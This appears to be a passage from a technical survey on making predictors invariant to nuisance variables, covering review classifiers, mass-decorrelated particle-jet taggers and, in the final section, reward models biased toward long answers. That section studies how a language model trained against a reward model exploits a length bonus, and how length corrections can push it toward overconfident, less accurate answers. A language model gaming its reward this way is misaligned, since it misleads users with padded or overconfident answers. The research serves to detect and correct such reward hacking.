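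The last two rows of the table show the limits of this approach. In both, the average of w rises by 2 and nothing else about c and w changes, so the unlabelled data look identical. Yet the predictor should keep w in one case and drop it in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the covariates is enough to make this choice in such situations. The method also needs training environments in which some shifts have already disrupted the feature. It outperformed fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, but the gains on census income data were small.

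### What to check before weighting

We first need to know how the label was produced, and MNLI shows that this may require reading the annotators' instructions. We then need to know how the nuisance became linked to the label. Weights of p(y)/p(y|z) suit a nuisance that the label produces, or one that became linked to the label through selection. They can do harm if the link runs through a feature that itself determines the label, as the level of detail did.

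A stress test on an ordinary predictor is easy to run and can show that weighting is unnecessary. In the first review example, editing the tone would not change the predictions of a well-trained ERM model, so there is no dependence on tone to remove. But the edit must change only the tone, and swapping adjectives in a real review may also make it less informative.

With labelled data from two sources, we can test the assumption behind the weights by comparing examples that share both label and nuisance. Suppose a second website has the same readers, but 90% of its detailed reviews are negative. Among helpful positive reviews, 97% are detailed on the first site and 31% on the second, so p(x|y,z) has changed. On both sites, readers find 80% of detailed reviews helpful. Kaur and colleagues show that tests of this kind can identify the type of link between nuisance and label, provided that every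 nuisance is recorded, all the nuisances linked to the label have the same type of link, and the stable features have the same distribution in every source. Without such conditions, they say, the type of link has to come from knowledge of the subject.

A test set made by subsampling can't replace the second source. If a researcher reverses the link by keeping some combinations of label and nuisance more often than others, p(x|y,z) stays the same whatever the causal direction. On such a test set, the weighted predictor would appear to work even in the first review example. The bird and X-ray tests in earlier sections were mostly built this way, so they could not have exposed the problem.

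A single data set cannot settle the question, however large it is. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) makes the general point that causal properties are not properties of the joint distribution of the training examples, so even infinite data don't contain them. The figures from the first example fit equally well with a second story, in which the label is the reviewer's own opinion and agrees with the tone 74% of the time because of who wrote reviews. Opinion and tone then jointly determine how detailed the text is, with the same frequencies as before, so every count of detail, tone and label is identical. If the link between opinion and tone now disappears, the correct probability for a detailed positive review is 0.58, which the weights produce. If the label is instead the readers' verdict, the correct probability is still 0.80.

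## Particle jets: removing dependence on mass with an accurate simulator

In particle physics, the label certainly produces the covariates. When two protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a heavy particle may form, decay and leave traces in a detector, and physicists can simulate each step. They can therefore balance their training data by generating more. This approach failed for bird photographs and X-rays when the generator had to learn from a few thousand images.

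A quark or gluon that flies out of a collision turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Heavy particles such as the W boson, the Higgs boson and the top quark often decay into several quarks. If the heavy particle moves fast enough, the quarks' jets merge into a single wide jet. A tagger is a classifier that predicts from the particles in a jet whether they came from a heavy particle (the signal) or from an ordinary quark or gluon (the background).

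The nuisance is the jet's mass m, which follows from the total energy E and momentum p of its particles as m² = E² − p², in units where the speed of light is 1. Jets from W bosons have masses near 80 GeV and jets from Higgs bosons near 125 GeV. For scale, a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV. Background jets have a wide range of masses, with fewer at higher masses. Unlike the ground under a cow, the mass is a real property of the particle. It is also one of the best clues to what the particle was, according to *Identification of heavy, energetic, hadronically decaying particles using machine-learning techniques* (2020), by the collaboration that runs CMS, one of the LHC's large detectors. Physicists treat it as a nuisance because of what they do after tagging.

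### How an accurate tagger can create a false peak

Physicists look for a particle as a peak in the mass spectrum of the jets that pass the tagger. They estimate the background under the peak from the number of jets at masses on either side. Suppose 90,000 background jets have masses of 50–70 GeV, 60,000 have masses of 70–90 GeV and 40,000 have masses of 90–110 GeV. A tagger that passes 1% of them at every mass leaves 900, 600 and 400. If physicists assume the background falls by the same factor from each range to the next, they can use the outer two counts to estimate the middle one as √(900 × 400) = 600, which matches the actual background. An extra 100 W jets in the middle range would then show up as a clear excess over that estimate.

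Another tagger has learned that W jets have masses near 80 GeV. It passes 1% of the background in the middle range but only 0.2% on either side, which leaves 180, 600 and 80 background jets. The prediction for the middle is now √(180 × 80) = 120, so physicists would see 480 unexplained jets even if the data contained no W bosons. By the usual measures, this tagger is still the better classifier, because it lets through 860 background jets instead of 1,900.

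Physicists call this distortion sculpting. *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* (2020) explains that leaving the mass out of the inputs doesn't prevent it, because a network can infer the mass from the jet's particles. A tagger that relies on the W boson's mass is also poor at finding similar particles with other masses, which is a problem when searching for undiscovered particles, whose masses are unknown.

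To avoid sculpting, background jets must have the same chance of passing at every mass. For this, the score only needs to be independent of z among background jets, a weaker condition than joint independence.

### Flattening the spectrum or moving the threshold

The simplest remedy, which physicists call planing, is to weight the training jets until signal and background have the same mass spectrum. A jet of class C in mass bin j gets the weight

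A_C / n_j,

where n_j is the number of jets of that class in the bin and A_C is a constant for the class. In the example, a background jet in the top range would count 2.25 times as much as one in the bottom range. The result is the nuisance-randomised distribution with a uniform p(z), so these weights differ from p(y)/p(y|z) only in the choice of p(z).

Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, point out that planing does not guarantee an independent score. Suppose 4% of light background jets have the two-pronged shape of a W jet, but only 1% of heavy ones do. A tagger that looks only at shape will pass light background jets at four times the rate of heavy ones, even if it has learned nothing about mass itself. CMS nevertheless found that randomly discarding background jets from the training data until the mass spectra matched was sufficient for one tagger, ImageTop-MD, which has fairly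 simple inputs.

Another method, the designed decorrelated tagger (DDT), leaves the tagger unchanged and makes the threshold depend on the mass. In CMS's version, the new score is the old score minus its 5th percentile among simulated background jets of the same mass and momentum. Selecting jets with negative new scores then passes 5% of the background at every mass and momentum. This pass rate is guaranteed only at that threshold, and only if the simulated background is accurate. Moving the threshold also doesn't improve the tagger's ability to recognise particles whose masses were absent from its training data.

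### An adversary that tries to recover the mass

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, train the tagger together with a second network, the adversary, which receives only the tagger's score and estimates the probability of each value of the nuisance. The tagger minimises

L_f − λ L_r,

where L_f is its own loss and L_r is the adversary's, while the adversary tries to make L_r small. The method also works for a continuous nuisance such as mass.

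Suppose background jets are light, medium or heavy equally often, and a tagger gives a score of 1 to the medium ones and 0 to the others. An adversary that predicts the mass without seeing the score has an average loss of at least ln 3 = 1.10. With the score, the minimum falls to (2/3) ln 2 = 0.46, because a score of 1 identifies the mass and a score of 0 leaves two equally likely possibilities. The tagger can raise this minimum by up to 0.64 by making the score independent of the mass.

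Louppe and colleagues prove that, for λ = 1, the objective is never lower than H(Y|X) − H(Z), where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. The tagger's loss is at least H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the jet. The best adversary's loss is at most H(Z), which it reaches when the tagger's score reveals nothing about the nuisance. The objective therefore reaches the bound only if the tagger is both as accurate as possible and independent of the nuisance. Often no such tagger exists, and λ then sets how much accuracy to give up for independence. They do not prove that alternating updates with a limited number of adversary steps find the solution.

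Their physics experiment used pileup as the nuisance instead of mass. Pileup consists of extra proton collisions that add stray particles to a jet, and the simulated events had either no extra collisions or an average of 50. They measured how strongly 100 W jets would stand out from 1,000 background jets, accounting for uncertainty about the background. This measure peaked at 7 without the adversary and at about 7.8 with λ = 10, so losing some accuracy can improve a search. Setting λ = 500 lowered the peak because the tagger lost too much accuracy.

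Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, used the method to make a tagger's scores independent of jet mass. The tagger was designed to detect a hypothetical particle and received the particle's assumed mass as an input. The adversary had to receive the assumed mass too, because otherwise the scores were independent of jet mass only on average over the assumed masses, not for each one.

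CMS used an adversary in its DeepAK8-MD tagger (MD means "mass-decorrelated"), together with weights that flattened the mass and momentum spectra. The adversary predicted the mass of background jets in 10 GeV bins. It trained for ten steps for every tagger step so that it could keep up with the tagger. Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, also used mass bins, because this made training more stable than predicting the exact mass.

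### Distance correlation

Kasieczka and Shih replace the adversary with a formula for distance correlation, the penalty that Müller and Berens later used on medical images. Take three background jets at random, with masses m, m′ and m″ and scores s, s′ and s″. The squared distance covariance is

dCov²(m, s) = ⟨|m − m′| |s − s′|⟩ + ⟨|m − m′|⟩⟨|s − s′|⟩ − 2⟨|m − m′| |s − s″|⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages. The first term is large if jets that differ in mass also differ in score. If mass and score are independent, each average splits into a product and the terms cancel. Dividing by dCov(m, m) · dCov(s, s) gives the squared distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1.

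For the tagger that picks out medium jets, the ordinary correlation between mass and score is zero if the three masses are evenly spaced, because the score rises and then falls as mass increases. The squared distance correlation is 0.32, so a penalty based on it would detect the dependence.

The training loss is the usual one plus λ times the squared distance correlation, calculated on the background jets in each batch. λ is the only new setting. An adversary needs its own architecture and learning rates, and training can diverge because the two networks have opposing objectives. For their comparison, Kasieczka and Shih trained the tagger alone, then the adversary alone, then both together, with settings they tuned by hand.

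### The methods on one benchmark

*Performance of mass-decorrelated jet substructure observables for hadronic two-body decay tagging* (2018) compared five methods for ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC. Kasieczka and Shih recreated most of this W-tagging study and added planing and distance correlation. They set the threshold to keep half of the W jets and measured rejection, the total number of background jets divided by the number that pass. They measured independence from mass with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the background's mass spectra before and after tagging, which is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra that don't overlap.

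| Method | What it modifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DDT | One measure of two-pronged shape | Less rejection than the adversary at equal independence |
| Threshold fitted from similar jets | Another single shape measure | Less rejection than the adversary at equal independence |
| uBoost, which reweights masses with uneven pass rates | Boosted decision trees | Less rejection than the adversary at equal independence |
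| Adversary | Neural networks | Among the best |
| Distance correlation | Neural networks | About the same as the adversary |
| Planing | Neural networks | On the distance-correlation curve, but at a single point |

For the neural networks, greater independence from mass came with lower rejection. A convolutional network on images of jets reached a divergence of about 0.001 with the distance-correlation penalty. For small distortions, this corresponds to a typical change of about 7% in the share of jets in each mass bin. In the earlier example, 7% of 600 jets is 42, more than the random variation of about 24. But a gradual tilt in the spectrum does little harm, because only a distortion that looks like a peak could be mistaken for a particle.

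Planing did well despite having no guarantee, although it offers no way to give up some rejection for more independence. DDT's poor result is harder to interpret, because the benchmark applied DDT to a single variable but applied the adversary to a network with many inputs. Moreno, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̄ decays*, applied DDT to a full network and found it more robust and more effective than either an adversary or reweighting.

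### What the lost rejection is worth

CMS describes some loss of discrimination as inevitable, and its ordinary DeepAK8 tagger did outperform DeepAK8-MD. But rejection is measured over background jets of all masses, including those that a search for W bosons would ignore. In the first example, the tagger that passes 1% of background jets at every mass and the tagger that uses mass both let through 600 jets between 70 and 90 GeV, so physicists who look only at that range lose nothing by choosing the mass-independent one.

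Real taggers come close to this in some cases. Selecting jets near the top quark's mass after using the mass-independent version of ImageTop gave nearly the same sensitivity as the full network. However, *Improving ATLAS Hadronic Object Performance with ML/AI Algorithms* (2023) reports that such a selection recovered only part of the lost performance for an adversarial W tagger at ATLAS.

At the benchmark's highest levels of independence from mass, the convolutional network was no better than a simpler network with hand-designed inputs. Part of its advantage elsewhere may therefore have come from estimating the mass better.

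### Simulating particles of every mass

Weighting can't balance W jets against background jets at 200 GeV, because there are hardly any W jets of that mass. A simulator can remove this lack of overlap, because the user sets the heavy particle's mass. CMS has moved towards this approach, as *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) and *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) describe.

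| CMS tagger | Masses of the simulated signal | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAK8-MD | Those of the known particles | Flat weights and an adversary |
| DeepDoubleX | 15–250 GeV | Weights that match the signal's mass spectrum to the background's |
| ParticleNet-MD | Variable | Flat weights for mass and momentum |
| Particle transformer | 15–250 GeV | Uniform sampling of mass and momentum in each class |

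The simulator's user cannot directly set the mass of a background jet, because that mass comes from the random radiation of a quark or gluon. The recent taggers are therefore trained on signal jets simulated at many masses, with weighting or sampling to balance the mass spectra of signal and background.

A learned image generator failed, but the simulator works because most of its content doesn't come from the training data. One program calculates the collision from quantum field theory, another simulates how quarks and gluons turn into jets, and a third tracks the particles through the detector. Researchers can change the Higgs boson's mass without changing the rest of the physics, even to values that no real Higgs boson has. Signal and background also pass through the same detector simulation, so a predictor is less likely to infer the label from the simulation's flaws.

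Even so, somebody has to decide what should stay fixed when the mass changes. The particle transformer looks for Higgs bosons that decay into two W bosons. At the real Higgs mass of 125 GeV, one W boson has its normal mass of about 80 GeV and the other has to be lighter. If the simulated Higgs mass varies while the normal W mass stays at 80 GeV, both W bosons have to be lighter than normal at low Higgs masses, and both can have their normal mass at high ones. CMS found that keeping the normal W mass fixed made the tagger worse on Higgs bosons with the real mass and biased it with respect to mass. CMS therefore varied the W mass too, keeping it at 0.64 times the Higgs mass.

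At the same signal efficiency, the transformer let through up to ten times fewer background jets than DeepAK8-MD, and its selections consistently distorted the mass spectrum less. CMS attributes the smaller distortion to the simulated masses, which remove the need to train a network with competing objectives. But the transformer also has a newer architecture and 2.3 million parameters instead of about 500,000, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the better rejection came from dropping the adversary.

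The same network also estimates the jet's mass as a second task, so its internal representation must contain information about the mass. A joint-independence penalty on that representation would prevent this. Physicists only need the score to be independent of mass, which it very nearly is for background jets.

The independence from mass holds only within the simulated range. In a search for heavier particles, the transformer was about a third as efficient for signals above 250 GeV as for those below. CMS also saw some distortion in the tails of the background spectrum and plans to widen the simulated range.

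Other recent work follows the same approach. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) describes a tagger trained on simulated particles of 30 to 200 GeV, which helps decide which collisions to keep during data-taking. For *Measurement of the jet mass in hadronic decays of boosted W bosons* (2026), CMS trained ParticleNet-MD on signals with a uniform mass distribution and flattened the spectra with weights. CMS still applied DDT afterward, evidently because balanced training data did not make the score independent enough of mass for a precise measurement.

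### Where simulation and data differ

The simulator is least reliable in the step where quarks and gluons turn into jets, because that calculation depends partly on approximate models. A tagger that examines every particle in a jet is sensitive to the details of those models. Physicists therefore measure a scale factor, the tagger's efficiency on real jets divided by its efficiency on simulated ones, and use it to correct the simulation.

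This requires real jets of a known type, and pure samples of Higgs jets don't exist. For Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks, CMS uses stand-ins, such as jets from Z bosons or gluons that produce the same pair of quarks. Better taggers make this harder because they can distinguish the gluon jets from the Higgs jets.

Decays into four quarks have no good stand-in. For the particle transformer, CMS compared the radiation patterns of single quarks in real and simulated W jets, then corrected each of the four sprays in a Higgs jet separately. Across eight combinations of signal and selection, the scale factors ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, with upward uncertainties of 0.14 to 0.22. In a search for pairs of Higgs bosons, the uncertainty in these factors was the second-largest source of uncertainty, after the limited number of background events.

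CMS tested the correction on real top-quark jets. The χ² mismatch between data and simulation fell from 20.7 to 16.6, where about 20 is expected from chance alone. The simulation was therefore compatible with the data before the correction, so the test could not show much improvement.

A less detailed simulator can even mislead researchers about which tagger is best. When ATLAS retested several top-quark taggers with a full detector simulation, two of them did worse than in earlier studies with a simplified one. The benchmark by Kasieczka and Shih used the same simplified program, but its results agreed closely with those of ATLAS.

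Scale factors for the signal also don't test whether background jets pass at the same rate at every mass. CMS checked this for the transformer on simulated background jets, so an error in how the simulation links a jet's shape to its mass could still distort the mass spectrum of real jets.

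## Reward models: removing the preference for long answers

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This training changes the data the reward model scores, whereas a jet tagger has no effect on the jets that reach the detector. If the scores contain even a small bonus for length, the language model learns to write longer answers, and the reward model may soon have to score answers longer than almost any in its training data.

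The training data are comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Let r(q, a) be the score of answer a to prompt q. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(rater prefers a₁ to a₂) = σ( r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂) ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An answer that scores one point higher therefore wins 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The covariates are the prompt and the answers, the label is the rater's choice and the nuisance is length. Raters choose after reading, so the label depends on the covariates, as it did with helpful reviews.

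In the test comparisons that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used in *ODIN*, raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with the raters on 70% of pairs, so it did little better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

### How optimisation shifts the data

The language model trains to maximise

average score − β · KL(new model ‖ original model),

where the second term keeps it close to where it started. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the original answers have an average length of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a standard deviation of 50 and a normal distribution, and the score rises by 0.01 per token. The average length then rises by

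0.01 × 50² / β = 25/β tokens.

With β = 0.1, the new average is 450 tokens, five standard deviations above the old one. The original model would write an answer that long about once in 3.5 million attempts, so raters will hardly ever have compared such answers. A β of 1 would limit the increase to 25 tokens, but it would shrink every real improvement by a factor of ten. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that a larger β limited the growth in length but also lowered the quality of the answers.

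In earlier sections, the link between nuisance and label changed because someone used the predictor in a different place. Here, using the predictor itself changes the link, and shifts the data toward whatever the predictor overvalues.

### A penalty across length bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score would not change if only the length had been different. They sort answers into bins by length and add a maximum mean discrepancy penalty for each pair of bins:

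ranking loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

As with the review models, a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. The researchers tested an unconditional version of the penalty and a conditional one that compares the bins separately for chosen and rejected answers.

For the length experiments, they trained reward models and language models based on Llama-3 8B, using the Alpaca comparison data. Both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This shows that its preference for length weakened, but not whether it became neutral or began to favor short answers.

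The table gives exact figures for two other nuisances. In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. In another, they selected film reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as acting, and trained the model to classify sentiment. The last two columns are averages over three concepts, and a bias of zero is ideal.

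| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers contained the phrase | Accuracy on reviews with the concept | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 74% | 18 |
| Conditional penalty | 20% | 58% | 6 |
| Unconditional penalty | 63% | 88% | 12 |

The conditional penalty suits the first experiment because the researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was chosen. On the film reviews, this penalty reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy by 16 points, while the unconditional penalty improved both measures. Both penalties raised accuracy substantially on restaurant reviews, so the conditional penalty doesn't always lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the cause of the drop on film reviews to future work.

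### A separate output for length

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices, and two extra terms push the outputs apart:

ranking loss(r_Q + r_L) + |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|.

Here ρ is the correlation within a training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the parameters of the two outputs. The length output captures whatever length explains, and the quality output should be uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard r_L and train the language model on r_Q alone. Setting w_Q = 0 would trivially satisfy the constraints, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of both parameter vectors.

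They trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people, with Vicuna-7B as the base model.

| Measure on test comparisons | Ordinary | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score and length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

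The correlation almost disappears, and accuracy barely changes. But the last row, which is a worst-group accuracy, is still below 50%. If raters chose the shorter answer half the time, the ordinary model would score 63% and ODIN 64%.

When GPT-4 judged answers against those of the original model, language models trained on r_Q scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward at any average length above 210 tokens. They did so even though the ordinary reward had more tuning, including a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's, but their instructions listed brevity among the criteria.

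### No correlation overall, but a preference within each prompt

A batch mixes answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no comparison, but it can change the correlation between score and length across prompts. A reward model can therefore reduce this correlation and still give higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt.

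Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words, with scores of 0 and 1. Another has answers of 350 and 400 words, with scores of −1/6 and 5/6. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. A language model trained on these scores chooses only among answers to the same prompt, so it will still learn to write more. This may be one reason why ODIN does badly when the shorter answer should win. The length bins of Wang and colleagues also mix prompts.

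In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published correction that subtracts the trend of score with length. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four leading models ended up preferring shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. On maths questions, all five models ended up preferring longer answers.

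### Comparisons with answers to other prompts

Besides length, features such as bold type, bullet points and stock openings can sway a reward model, and nobody can list them all. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) treat every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as a nuisance, and add training comparisons in which such features don't predict the winner.

They take answers from other prompts in the same data. Suppose a prompt asks for a soup recipe, and the data also contain answers about tax and about chess. Three rules label the new pairs:

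- Between two soup recipes, the raters' original choice wins.
- A soup recipe beats an answer about tax, even if raters rejected that recipe and chose that tax answer.
- An answer about tax and one about chess tie.

In the second kind of pair, the recipe is equally likely to be the shorter or longer answer, and equally likely to have bold type or lack it. The method therefore balances features that nobody recorded, which importance weights cannot do.

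Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons and a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it. The rules produce 14 times as many new pairs, most of them easy. They sampled half of these and kept the ones where the original reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million comparisons. The chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time in the original data, but in the enlarged data chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, probably because the filter kept pairs that a model biased toward long answers gets wrong.

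But these pairs don't force the network to ignore length. It could score relevant answers above irrelevant ones and still score the longer answer higher when both are relevant. That rule fits every added pair. A classifier could likewise apply separate rules to real and generated photographs. The paper's proof that the added data remove the influence of such features doesn't cover networks that switch rules in this way.

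In practice, the method reduced answer length. The table compares language models trained on pairs that each reward model ranked. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would beat GPT-4 if answer lengths were equal.

| Reward model | Average answer, characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
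| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| RRM without ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |

The ties made almost no difference. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that features such as length matter less in maths and code. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate project, also reports that the added comparisons are effective. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards answers from which a model can recover the prompt's intent.

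### Rewriting twice

A more direct way to teach or test invariance is to change only the nuisance in an answer. Language models can write such counterfactuals. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on two kinds of generated pairs. Some pairs differ in a quality such as factuality, while others differ mainly in superficial features and are treated as ties.

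Like generated images, the rewritten text has flaws. A language model asked to shorten an answer may also correct its spelling, tidy its formatting or make its tone more formal. If the score then rises, the increase may be due entirely to these other changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this when they measure how a finished reward model responds to an attribute. They rewrite each answer to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites without using the original answer.

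In one of their examples, the attribute that shouldn't matter is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that start with one.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o, which wrote both, removed the typos from each.

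To see when this works, let w be the attribute and e everything that a rewrite may change by accident. Suppose the score is a sum,

r = r₁(w, fixed features) + r₂(e).

For an original that has the attribute, the two comparisons then give

original − rewrite = effect of w + r₂(e_original) − r₂(e_rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of w + r₂(e_second) − r₂(e_first).

The last two terms of the second line cancel on average if e_second and e_first have the same distribution. The method therefore relies on the assumptions that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these assumptions.

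A sentiment classifier also served as a stand-in for a reward model, because length should hardly affect its scores. As the share of long reviews that were positive increased, a direct comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate drifted the other way, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On real reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than direct comparisons suggested. One model, designed to correct several biases of another, had improved less on length than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity.

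It is hard to tell whether the first assumption holds for length, because a model that lengthens an answer may add a useful example, and a model that then shortens it may delete that example. If the example is worth half a point, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of length includes that half point. Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition of length.

### When length is partly legitimate

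An answer can be longer because it contains more information or more padding. Suppose an answer's length is z = i + p, where i is the amount of information, p is the amount of padding, and the two are independent with variance 1. The answer's true quality is i, but raters also give half a point per unit of length, so their score is i + 0.5z = 1.5i + 0.5p.

Subtracting only the raters' bonus leaves i. To make the score independent of length, the developer has to subtract a full z instead, which leaves 0.5i − 0.5p. The last two columns show how far training on each score shifts the average answer, in multiples of 1/β.

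| Score | Correlation with length | Correlation with quality | Shift in information | Shift in padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' score, 1.5i + 0.5p | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonus removed, i | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent of length, 0.5i − 0.5p | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct score has a correlation of 0.71 with length, so it would fail a test that requires zero correlation. The independent score tracks quality less well than the raters' biased score. It ranks answers of equal length perfectly, but when extra information makes an answer longer, it gives that information only half the credit it deserves. It also penalises padding as strongly as it rewards information. Weighting the comparisons until length no longer predicts the winner would do similar harm, as it did with detailed reviews.

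The actual nuisance is padding, which nobody records. The developer could measure its effect directly by rewriting answers to add words but no information, then comparing the scores. In this example, the difference would be half a point, which is the amount the developer should subtract.

Current reward models show signs of overcorrecting for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school maths questions, where an answer can become longer without becoming more or less correct. They compared incorrect answers of about 184 words with correct ones that were either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several leading models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, chose the correct answer more often when it was concise,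 and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a verbose correct one.

The researchers corrected this without retraining. They took the average difference between the network's internal representations of verbose and concise correct answers, then removed that direction from every representation. This narrowed the gap for both kinds of model. On a broader set of answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 in one of the leading models. So a reward model can score padded maths answers lower and still score longer answers higher overall. When each model picked the best of 64 answers to maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

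### Whether removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
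| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the tendency to give in to users changed significantly.

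A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Suppose that length and confidence each have variance 1 among the original model's answers and a covariance of −0.5, because confident answers are shorter. If the score rises by one point per unit of either, training shifts each by (1 − 0.5)/β = 0.5/β. Without the reward for length, training shifts length by −0.5/β and confidence by 1/β, so the correction doubles the rise in confidence even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

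If the covariance were zero, confidence would rise by 1/β with or without the correction. The side effect therefore depends on the language model, and a benchmark of ready-made answers doesn't contain that information. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four language models for which the same reward model and correction lead to different outcomes, from clean success to lower quality. Any score computed on a fixed set of answers is the same in all four cases, even if it uses each answer's true quality.

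The experiment used one small language model and a fixed penalty per token, so it doesn't show that ODIN, RRM or a penalty across bins has the same side effect. But there is no evidence to rule it out either, because Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none whose paper measured the language model's confidence after training. Twelve of the papers reported better answers from the trained model but didn't track enough of the other biases. The researchers recommend testing each correction on at least two language models and reporting length, confidence and agreement with users alongside quality.

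Newer methods correct several biases at once. *HARVE* (2026) covers 13 patterns that lead reward models to give wrong scores, and removes several directions, rather than one, from the final layer. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits only the final layer, and for each new data set it selects the attributes that most influence the scores. Both report more robust reward models. By the theorem above, better results on fixed answers can't show how a language model trained against the edited scores would behave.
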